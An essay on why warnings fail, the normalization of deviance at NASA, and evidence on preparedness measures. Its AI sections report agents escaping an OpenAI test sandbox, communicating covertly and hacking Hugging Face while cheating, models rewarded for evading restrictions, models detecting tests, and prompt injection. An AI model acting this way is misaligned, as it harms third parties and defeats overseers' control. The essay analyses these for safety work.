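Campaigners tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people to see which made them want to act (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After* stirred public concern about nuclear war, but argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages cannot show which is right. Participants may simply have thought extinction less likely than losing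 a job.

The research comes from people who want to mobilize the public. They argue that concern about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks, but the rules people demand may not do that. A voter worried about jobs might ask for retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would help a government contain a runaway AI system.

The results also provide little evidence about how ministers and executives respond to warnings. A warning that fails to get people to protest might still persuade an official to order a drill, which one official can approve without public enthusiasm. The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 rated emergency preparedness highly without a message about their children.

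A government could test different messages on its own staff at little cost. It could send its emergency planners summaries of the same AI incident, with half receiving a version that stressed the lack of damage and half a version that described what could have happened. It would then count how many in each group asked a developer for more information or checked who had the authority to respond.

### Small stakes and large institutions

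Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the flood insurance experiments, only one person in 100 played for real money, and the researchers paid that person based on one randomly chosen round. Someone who declined insurance in the simplest version had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $45 by doing so. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but senior officials don't pay for disasters out of their own pockets either, so the low stakes may be realistic in their case.

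Imagined disasters can also provoke stronger reactions than real ones. After Hurricane Katrina, bystanders who imagined being hit expected much more damage than evacuees had suffered, and were much less likely to say they would return home. The hurricane experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a short account of a near miss affects someone who has lived through many storms.

Using students is a smaller problem for the near-miss research, because NASA employees and contractors made the same error as the students when they rated managers. Expertise may help people spot a damaged part without helping them judge the manager who ignored it.

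Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, and colleagues, who found that NASA recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. NASA's leaders did not choose at random which projects to call important, so people may also have watched those projects more closely for other reasons. Still, the finding suggests that an organization's reaction to a near miss depends on more than the psychology of its staff, and that leaders may be able to improve it.

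Institutions also decide in groups and over years, while most participants in these experiments decided alone and in one sitting. Dillon-Merrill asks which view would win if some members of a group saw a near miss as a disaster avoided and others saw it as one that almost happened. In a company, the answer may depend on rank. Managers who saw only that the mission succeeded could outvote an engineer who saw the damaged part, unless a rule requires somebody to investigate the damage before the next launch.

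## How organizations learn to accept warning signs

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers who had seen damaged parts argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, but managers, who had seen missions succeed, overruled them. NASA launched the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying the decision. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which an organization departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and people inside come to see the departure as acceptable.

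### From first damage to accepted risk

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with a rubber O-ring and a backup ring at each joint to stop hot gas escaping. Under the original design, the gas should never have eroded the rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger disaster with the loss of a second shuttle, describes how NASA and its contractor responded when it did. They went through much the same steps each time:

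1. Engineers found damage that the design should have ruled out.
2. They analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much.
3. They made a small fix or accepted the risk, and the next shuttle came back safely.
4. NASA added the damage to its "experience base", the range of past results that it treated as safe.
5. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with this wider range instead of the original design.

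Each decision can look reasonable on its own. Suppose engineers accept any damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have seen. After ten increases of 20%, they would have accepted damage more than six times as bad as the original damage (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), although nobody approved a single increase of more than 20%.

A flight in January 1985 could have broken the cycle. The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, and when it returned, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the backup. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the erosion fell within the experience base, the backup ring was intact, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work got low priority and a year later they still had no test data.

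### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, described a relentless launch schedule, poor communication and apparent violations of NASA's rules. Journalists and academics mostly built on that account, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this kind of explanation the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule when they expect the benefit to outweigh the penalty.

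Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because it looked like a clear example of misconduct, she recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). In the 13th month of the project, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, who had spoken to many people the commission never heard. She concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

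This evidence is unusually good because the commission could compel people to testify and hand over documents. But managers who knew they were gambling would have had little reason to write it down, so an archive is better evidence of what the rules allowed than of what people privately feared.

Vaughan argues that the pressure on NASA changed what people there regarded as normal, so they could fly with a flaw without breaking rules. NASA had promised frequent, cheap launches and would not delay them for a problem it had not classed as a threat to the crew. Launches continued while engineers worked on a permanent fix for the joints.

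Each level of NASA's launch reviews condensed the findings of the level below, so senior managers learned less about the anomalies than the engineers knew. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains it as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. Everyone responsible also had to sign off on a launch, which the Board thought left no one accountable for it.

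Both problems affected the conference call on the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove it was unsafe, which they could not do without the missing data on cold.

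Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, voted among themselves without polling the engineers, and recommended launching. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, none of the 34 participants spoke. The launch went ahead at 36°F (2°C). Some of the engineers who had still objected later testified that management's authority had intimidated them.

### Columbia

NASA responded by redesigning the joint, moving shuttle management to its headquarters and setting up a new safety office. But on 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch.

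The shuttle's design had not allowed for foam strikes either, yet foam had hit it on earlier missions without causing a disaster. NASA repaired the damaged tiles after each flight, budgeted for the work and classed the strikes as "in-family", meaning within its past experience. In October 2002 an unusually large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers twice postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

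While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of foam hitting the wing asked for satellite pictures of it. Managers refused and told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", but the engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. According to Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* (2006), the shuttle programme's manager still doubted a few days after the accident that foam was the cause, and explained, "We were comfortable with it."

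The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how the reforms made after Challenger weakened over time. The safety office never received the direct authority over safety work that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut safety staff and relied more on contractors. The reforms may also have added to the danger, because the number of changes convinced people that the system must now be safe.

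Vaughan wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so its findings are weaker confirmation of her theory than they seem. But Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, also saw "echoes" of Challenger, and the history of foam strikes does not depend on her theory. Before Challenger, some engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings. The Board found no similar series of memos about the foam, which is troubling because NASA may have accepted the foam strikes even more fully than it had accepted the O-ring damage.

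### The critics and the problem of hindsight

Some critics think Vaughan lets the managers off too lightly. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, argues that calling the disaster a mistake hides who was responsible. Allinson notes that Vaughan herself wrote that top officials had purposefully weakened NASA's safety system. NASA also chose Thiokol's booster although it ranked last of four proposals for engineering design. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings, and senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the objections. In Allinson's view, a middle manager who followed the reporting rules and kept quiet was still to blame.

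Part of this disagreement arises because the accounts describe different people. An official can deliberately cut the safety budget, and an engineer working under that budget can then accept a damaged seal in good faith. The conference call is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account, because engineers who knew the joint well opposed the launch and their managers overruled them. Even so, a manager can sincerely trust years of past approvals and also push for the answer that suits the schedule.

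Allinson also draws on the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, who rejected the idea that partial erosion showed a margin of safety. Feynman argued that a bridge's design has failed if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam that should not crack at all, and that the uncracked two-thirds does not give the bridge a safety factor of three.

NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated 1 in 100 from past performance. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could hardly show which estimate was right, because a run of 24 successes was likely under both. Its probability is 79% (0.99^24) at a risk of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at 1 in 100,000. By February 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

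These odds also weaken an argument in Vaughan's favour. In her book, she predicted another accident because NASA had not removed the social causes of the first. But at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, a disaster is more likely than not within 69 flights, whatever its cause.

Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board objected that people playing Russian roulette know they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff did not see the O-rings that way. Several good flights would follow one with O-ring damage, and every mission produced other anomalies. When a defect clearly threatened the crew, as some wiring faults did, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months. The staff had to pick out the fatal anomaly before the accident, without the investigators' hindsight.

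### Telling normalization from learning

An organization cannot treat every surprise as an emergency, and some of its original limits will turn out to be too strict. Three questions, applied to NASA in the table, help to distinguish a sensible change of standard from normalization.

| Question | A sign of learning | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone set the limit in advance? | Staff write down what result would make them stop, and keep to it until they have reason to change it | The design allowed no erosion, but NASA accepted more of it over time | The design did not allow for strikes, but NASA came to treat them as maintenance |
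| Did new evidence justify the change? | Tests explain the cause and cover the conditions ahead | NASA relied on safe returns and had no data on cold | NASA never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing |
| Who could object? | Someone who does not answer for the schedule can stop the work | Engineers objected, but managers decided | Engineers asked for pictures, but managers refused |

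Evidence is the hardest of these to judge. A safe return is much stronger evidence when engineers also know why the damage happened. The Board found that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. If they had tested the O-ring joint across the full range of launch temperatures and found that it sealed in the cold, accepting some erosion could have counted as learning.

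The same questions apply to promises about AI. When leading developers weakened their pledges to pause, they cited their competitors' behaviour, which is not evidence that a model has become safer.

### Trust in unreliable AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main steps of his argument. Companies treat the output of language models as reliable, although the models do not consistently follow instructions. Attackers can make this worse through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security and become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last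 time".

An agent that completes 1,000 tasks without a serious error could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of clean trials. At that limit, a company that runs a million such tasks a year could have 3,000 serious errors. This estimate holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

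The comparison with NASA fits best when a company has drifted from a standard it set, as NASA did from a written design requirement. It fits less well when a company never decided how often people should check an agent's work, because there was no standard to drift from.

Companies can also have good reasons to check less. Suppose a company requires staff to approve every payment an AI agent proposes. It then hires testers who try 2,000 times to trick the agent, and its other safeguards stop every attempt. If the company dropped the approval for payments under £50 because of these results, that would be learning, especially if the security team could restore it at any time. The same change would be normalization if the company made it because six months had passed without an incident.

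Willison wondered whether anyone would care about these weaknesses unless they caused real harm that made headlines. An incident did make headlines seven months later, although it happened without an outside attacker.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. While trying to cheat on the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

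| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
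| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

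OpenAI understood what its agents had done about eight weeks after the first observation and nine days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had found the attack, published a warning and called in the FBI. OpenAI found the link within about a day of the 19 July alert and disclosed it the next day.

This history can be read as OpenAI ignoring its warnings. Staff twice saw agents doing things they were not supposed to do, and the tests continued. An anonymous employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" and that the company always tried to patch them. The patching sounds like NASA's small fixes between flights. Reuters also reported earlier red flags and said that OpenAI did not monitor such tests by default. OpenAI replied that the reports contained "several inaccuracies", but gave no examples when asked.

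The evidence that different groups at OpenAI held different information is stronger than the evidence for normalization. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although a team had seen some of it in May. The leaders repaired the damage they knew about and restarted the tests. This was a serious failure, but they could not have come to accept a warning that had not reached them.

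The decision of 27 June looks more like normalization, because the staff on call had seen the activity and traced it to the agents. If they let it pass because agents often did such things, they were normalizing it, as NASA did with the foam, but if they examined it and wrongly concluded that the agents could do no harm, they made an error of judgement.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, calls the difference important, and it is, because OpenAI admits that somebody failed only in the second version. The company may have had legal reasons for caution, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it about the incident earlier that week.

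The other reading is that OpenAI did what a responsible company should do after an accident. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible, paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and delayed a new model called Astra. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, whereas NASA kept launching shuttles after the cold flight of January 1985.

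OpenAI was under pressure to do much of this. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes industry calls for a fuller account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had already promised to share more when it disclosed its role, so outside pressure was not the only reason. But nobody can tell how much it would have published if the agents had damaged only its own systems.

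Both readings can be right because they cover different months. OpenAI missed or dismissed warnings in May, June and early July, then responded seriously once another company had been harmed. The earlier period matters more for preparedness. The first pause did not end the problem, since OpenAI paused training again after another escape.

### Applying the test to OpenAI

OpenAI had decided in advance that many of its agents should not reach the internet or communicate with one another. It seems to have set less clear limits for its staff. Its response plan now has clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. The rule will help only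 if managers support staff who stop work over what turns out to be a false alarm.

OpenAI's safety framework also set a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the incident showed the company's models had reached it. In its first disclosure (2026), OpenAI said it would take the results to its safety committees after finishing its review. A threshold is less useful as a warning if a company has to investigate a break-in to discover that a model may have crossed it.

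OpenAI's evidence about what would have prevented the incident also suffers from hindsight, since any monitor looks better when its designers already know what to look for. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But those monitors did not run on the tests involved, and OpenAI has since improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

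The incident was partly foreseeable, though its exact course was hard to predict. The research organization Epoch AI concluded afterwards that earlier independent tests, including some by Britain's AI Security Institute, had shown that models without safeguards could find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

OpenAI also found that during training it had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by getting around their restrictions. People in the near-miss experiments made a similar error when they gave lucky managers credit for success. OpenAI says it now makes more use of graders that judge how a model completes a task as well as whether it does.

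Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described pausing another unreleased model. That model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure may have led them to check their records, or made it easier to publish what they already knew. A company that admits an incident can seem worse than one that never checks for any.

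### Organizations that got away with it

Because researchers mostly study organizations that had disasters, case studies cannot show how much normalization raises the risk.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 organizations carry on despite a recurring anomaly, and the other 100 stop to fix it every time. If 1% of each group has a disaster, nine of the ten disasters will be in organizations that carried on. A researcher who studies only the disasters may blame normalization of the anomaly, although it made no difference. If fixing the anomaly had instead prevented every disaster among the 100, the researcher would find normalization in nine cases out of nine. The disasters alone look almost the same in both situations, even though fixing the anomaly helps only in the second.

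For AI, the missing cases are tests in which agents escaped and did no harm. There may be dozens, and continuing the test may have been the right decision in some of them. To find out, researchers would need every developer's record of such escapes, including how long staff took to notice and whether they stopped the test. They could then compare whether teams that stopped or teams that continued had more serious incidents over the following year.

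## Which interventions have measured effects

Confidential reports of small failures help people notice a risk. Aviation has collected them for 50 years, but researchers have no such record of AI agents that escaped from tests and did no harm. Other interventions address later steps between awareness and preparedness by making people pay for protection, showing them how to install it or testing whether it works. The evidence for them ranges from a study of nearly 600,000 insurance claims to questionnaires filled in after an exercise. AI policymakers have borrowed from most of these interventions, usually too recently for anyone to have measured the result.

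### Aviation's reports of small failures

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 pilots have sent their reports to NASA, which removes the names and passes on warnings. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. Reports can rise because pilots make more mistakes or because they admit more of them, so the totals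 do not show whether flying is getting safer.

In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose safety measures together. They studied past crashes, estimated how many of them each measure would have prevented, and agreed to adopt the most promising measures. One was a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in about ten years.

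It is hard to say how much of that fall the team caused. All the major airlines took part, so there was no comparison group. The FAA also required the ground-warning device, so airlines would have had to install it anyway, and flying had been getting safer for decades as aircraft and training improved.

Chance also affects the count when crashes are rare. Suppose a country that averaged six fatal crashes every few years had only one in the latest period of the same length, a fall of 83%. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing one crash or none would be under 2%. If the true average had halved to three, that chance would be about 20%. The fall is therefore good evidence that flying became safer, but the true improvement could be much smaller than 83%.

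Even a good reporting system can fail if nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records from roughly the previous three years contained more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other there, 85 of them very close.

The AI counterparts are California's and the EU's requirements to report serious incidents. New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027. California's law, Senate Bill 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office must publish its first anonymized summary in 2027, so there is little to evaluate yet.

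These duties differ from aviation reporting in ways that may matter. California can fine a company that fails to report, but it does not promise leniency to one that reports promptly. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escaped from a test but hurt nobody, whereas NASA collects reports of pilots' mistakes even when nobody is hurt.

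### Flood insurance after a flood

A disaster can make people take a risk seriously, but the effect may not last. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked flood insurance across the United States for 18 years, during which 643 floods were serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. It compared communities before and after a flood, assuming that the year a community flooded was random after accounting for its geography and national trends.

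Gallagher found that insurance uptake in flooded communities rose by 9% at its peak, or about 90 more policies for every 1,000 already in place. The effect then shrank steadily and was no longer detectable after nine years.

Insurance prices hardly changed after a flood, and residents could learn little about the odds from one more flood because most communities already had decades of flood records. People who had not been flooded but shared a television market with a flooded community also bought more insurance. Their response was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it was the same whether or not the flooded place had a flood history like their own. They seem to have responded more to the reminder than to the information.

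Residents may have forgotten the flood, or they may have moved away and been replaced by people who never saw it. Gallagher could not fully separate the two, but the flood's effect on insurance take-up faded faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. A ministry has the same problem when the officials who handled a crisis change jobs. Gallagher suggests insurance policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that households would not have to decide again each year as their memories fade.

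The effect does not always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied a large flood and found that the increase disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. One possible reason is that people outside the zone learned something new from the flood, because the map had put them outside the danger area. If this is right, an AI incident will have a more lasting effect on organizations that thought they were safe than on those that already expected trouble.

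### Practical help for households

People who believe in a risk may still not know what to do about it. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (Amberson, Heagele and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies with 6,149 participants. The studies compared active help, such as classes, counselling or supplies, with leaflets, standard care or the usual public information.

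In the six randomized trials that could be combined, help improved preparedness behaviour by about half a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who received help would be better prepared than about 70% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if help had no effect. The margin of error for the 70% estimate runs from 56% to 82%.

Amberson and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as very low. Many participants reported their own behaviour and knew which group they were in, and several studies lost many people before the end. Six of the 17 studies were about escaping a violent partner, which the review counted as a disaster, so the average does not describe floods and earthquakes alone.

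For supplies, the review had only two trials to combine. One found no effect and the other found a large one, so the combined estimate was compatible with anything from serious harm to an enormous benefit. This does not show that supplies are ineffective.

Written information alone can improve preparedness. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a review of intervention studies, describes a trial with Latino participants in the United States. Those who received written information raised their preparedness score from 29% to 52%, while those who joined a discussion group with a health worker went from 38% to 76%, a gain about 15 percentage points larger. But the discussion group was better prepared at the start, and 55 of the 242 participants were missing from the final survey.

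The Fix-it trial tested practical training, including how to secure furniture and other objects against earthquakes. Researchers gave two three-hour workshops to people in Seattle and in Turkey and followed them for a year. Preparedness rose in both countries, with larger gains for earthquakes in Turkey and for fires in the United States. The researchers also visited people's homes to see what they had done, which is better evidence than a questionnaire.

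The comparison groups also changed their behaviour, perhaps because a visitor was coming to inspect their homes. They had other reasons to change too. *Face-to-face interventions increase household preparedness for disasters*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that during the study there was an attempted coup in Turkey and a widely read article warned of a devastating earthquake in Seattle. Without a comparison group, the researchers could have mistaken the effects of these events for the effects of their workshops.

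Several studies of free supplies are open to that mistake. In *Nurses Taking on Readiness Measures (N-TORM)*, 31 elderly or frail people worked through a booklet with a nurse and received a disaster kit. Their average preparedness score rose from 5.5 to 20.2, but part of the score measured supplies the study had just given them. In *Disaster Preparedness in Families With Children With Special Health Care Needs* (2016), Bagwell, Liggin and colleagues gave families starter kits, and the share with an emergency information form rose from 43% to 79%. Neither study had a comparison group.

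In *Preparing Families of Children with Special Health Care Needs for Disasters*, Baker, Baker and Flagg compared two groups of similar families. Both groups took a short class, and one also got extra incentives. Both improved, which suggests that the incentives added little. The study can't show how much the class helped, because it had no group that went without the class.

A household that owns an emergency kit may still be unable to cope. In *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency*, a study of Hurricane Ian, Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues (2025) note a lack of evidence that kits make households more self-sufficient.

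For AI, practical help might mean sending engineers to a hospital to set up a way of working without its AI systems, then rehearsing it with the staff. This would address the obstacle that companies in McKinsey's survey named most often, a lack of knowledge and training. No one seems to have published a trial of this approach.

### Rules that make people pay

Florida's building code is among the interventions with the best evidence, and it does not depend on what home buyers believe. After Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and exposed decades of poor construction, the state adopted one of the strictest codes in the country for all new homes.

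Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insured losses to estimate that the code cut wind damage by up to 72%. The code saved about $6 for every $1 it added to building costs and paid for itself in roughly eight years.

*Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that an earlier version of the study used 593,663 insurance claims worth over $8 billion, from a sample covering about an eighth of Florida's homes, along with wind records for 18 tropical storms. Homes built after 2000 had losses 47 to 72% lower than older ones, with fewer and smaller claims.

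The 72% is the top of that range, and BRINK News' *Building for Disaster* gives 53% from the same research. The ratio of benefits to costs varies even more. The earlier version of the study estimated 2.37 over 50 years, and two of the researchers, Simmons and Czajkowski (2019), later gave a range of 2 to 8. The code looks worth its cost on all these estimates. Newer homes also differ from older ones in location as well as age, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be.

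The code added an average of about $3,254 to the price of a new home. Buyers pay that, so legislators did not have to take the money from a clinic or a school, which avoids much of the political difficulty of spending on prevention. The short payback period also helps, since buyers can expect to recover the cost long before they pay off a 30-year mortgage.

However, a code for new homes takes time to protect a state. If 2% of older homes were replaced each year, about 18% of homes would meet the code after ten years. If each of those homes suffered 72% less damage, total losses would be about 13% lower. A rule for new AI models has the same limitation, because it does not cover older models that people have already downloaded.

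The Florida Panhandle provides some evidence that the state's decision mattered. Its cities were exempt from some of the most expensive provisions, partly because people thought violent hurricanes were less likely there. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, some cities improved their codes voluntarily. But according to Simmons and Czajkowski, the greatest improvement in the cities' ratings began when the state ended the exemption in 2007. Well-enforced local codes also reduced losses beyond the effect of the statewide rules.

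Rules on where and how to build near water also seem to work. In *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, Ostriker and Russo (2022) compared areas on either side of Florida's regulatory boundaries, before and after the rules began. They found less building in risky areas and more houses that were elevated. Their model implies that the rules reduced expected flood damage by 60%, with relocation accounting for a quarter of the reduction. Unlike the evidence on wind damage, the 60% figure is not a count of actual losses.

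A requirement to buy flood insurance has been much harder to evaluate. Since 1973 American homeowners with federally backed mortgages in high-risk areas have had to insure against floods, and their lenders are supposed to check. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, lists four attempts to estimate how many do:

| Published | Homes studied | Share insured or complying |
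|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4,200 properties in ten states | 90% |
| 2006 | About 750 homes nationwide | 75–80%, but 45–50% in the Northeast and Midwest |
| 2017 | A sample in New York City | 70% |
| 2020 | Homes with one type of federally insured mortgage | 65% in Florida, 50% in North Carolina |

GAO considers none of these figures conclusive and warns against comparing them because the studies used different methods. Calculating a reliable rate would require combining mortgage records, insurance policies and old flood maps, and no single body holds all of them. At least ten federal bodies share oversight, and Gallagher described the rule as "not widely enforced".

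The compliance rate would overstate the rule's effect because it includes homeowners who would have bought insurance anyway. If 70% of homeowners subject to the rule have insurance and 50% would have bought it without the rule, the rule has raised coverage by only 20 percentage points.

AI developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides how strict its framework is. The law makes it harder for a company to ignore its own promises. It cannot require a proven safeguard against losing control of AI, because nobody has one.

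Insurance for AI is at an even earlier stage, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it reduces accidents. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Neither California's law nor New York's requires frontier developers to buy insurance. Insurers could charge careful companies lower premiums, but they need loss records to identify them, and no insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes.

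### Bank stress tests

In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other American regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession. They published the results and told ten banks to raise about $75 billion in total. The government offered to provide the money if investors would not, so a bank that fell short had a way to raise what it needed.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2010 that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much, so the results gave them some new information. Confidence in the banks recovered that year, but the government was also rescuing the economy in several other ways.

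Banks have since learned how to look better on the tests. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in 2020 that tested banks improved their capital ratios relative to untested banks in the quarter when a test began, but that the improvement later reversed.

Other banks made lasting changes, but these moved the risk elsewhere. Kristle Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small businesses in riskier areas, and smaller banks gained market share there. If governments tested only the largest AI developers, risky work could similarly move to untested companies.

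The tests can also become too predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses projected for banks in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test, so the second test added little information. A bank can also pass a test that leaves out the danger it faces. The Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

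Outside audits are the nearest AI counterpart to bank stress tests, and the first ones due under the White House accord have not yet produced results to study. AI auditors would have a harder job than bank regulators, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test and some models can detect when they are being tested. Auditors also lack the centuries of data on loan losses that bank regulators can use to estimate the effects of a recession.

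### Crisis exercises

Exercises are the most direct way to test a plan before an emergency, and organizations hold many of them. But there is little evidence that they improve the response to real emergencies.

The United States has spent well over $20 billion since 2002 preparing for health emergencies. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports many anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

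Because large emergencies are rare, most evaluations of exercises rely on what happened during the exercise or what participants thought of it. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East* reports that countries that had practised together believed this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them. An exercise may help people make useful contacts without revealing problems such as an outdated emergency telephone number.

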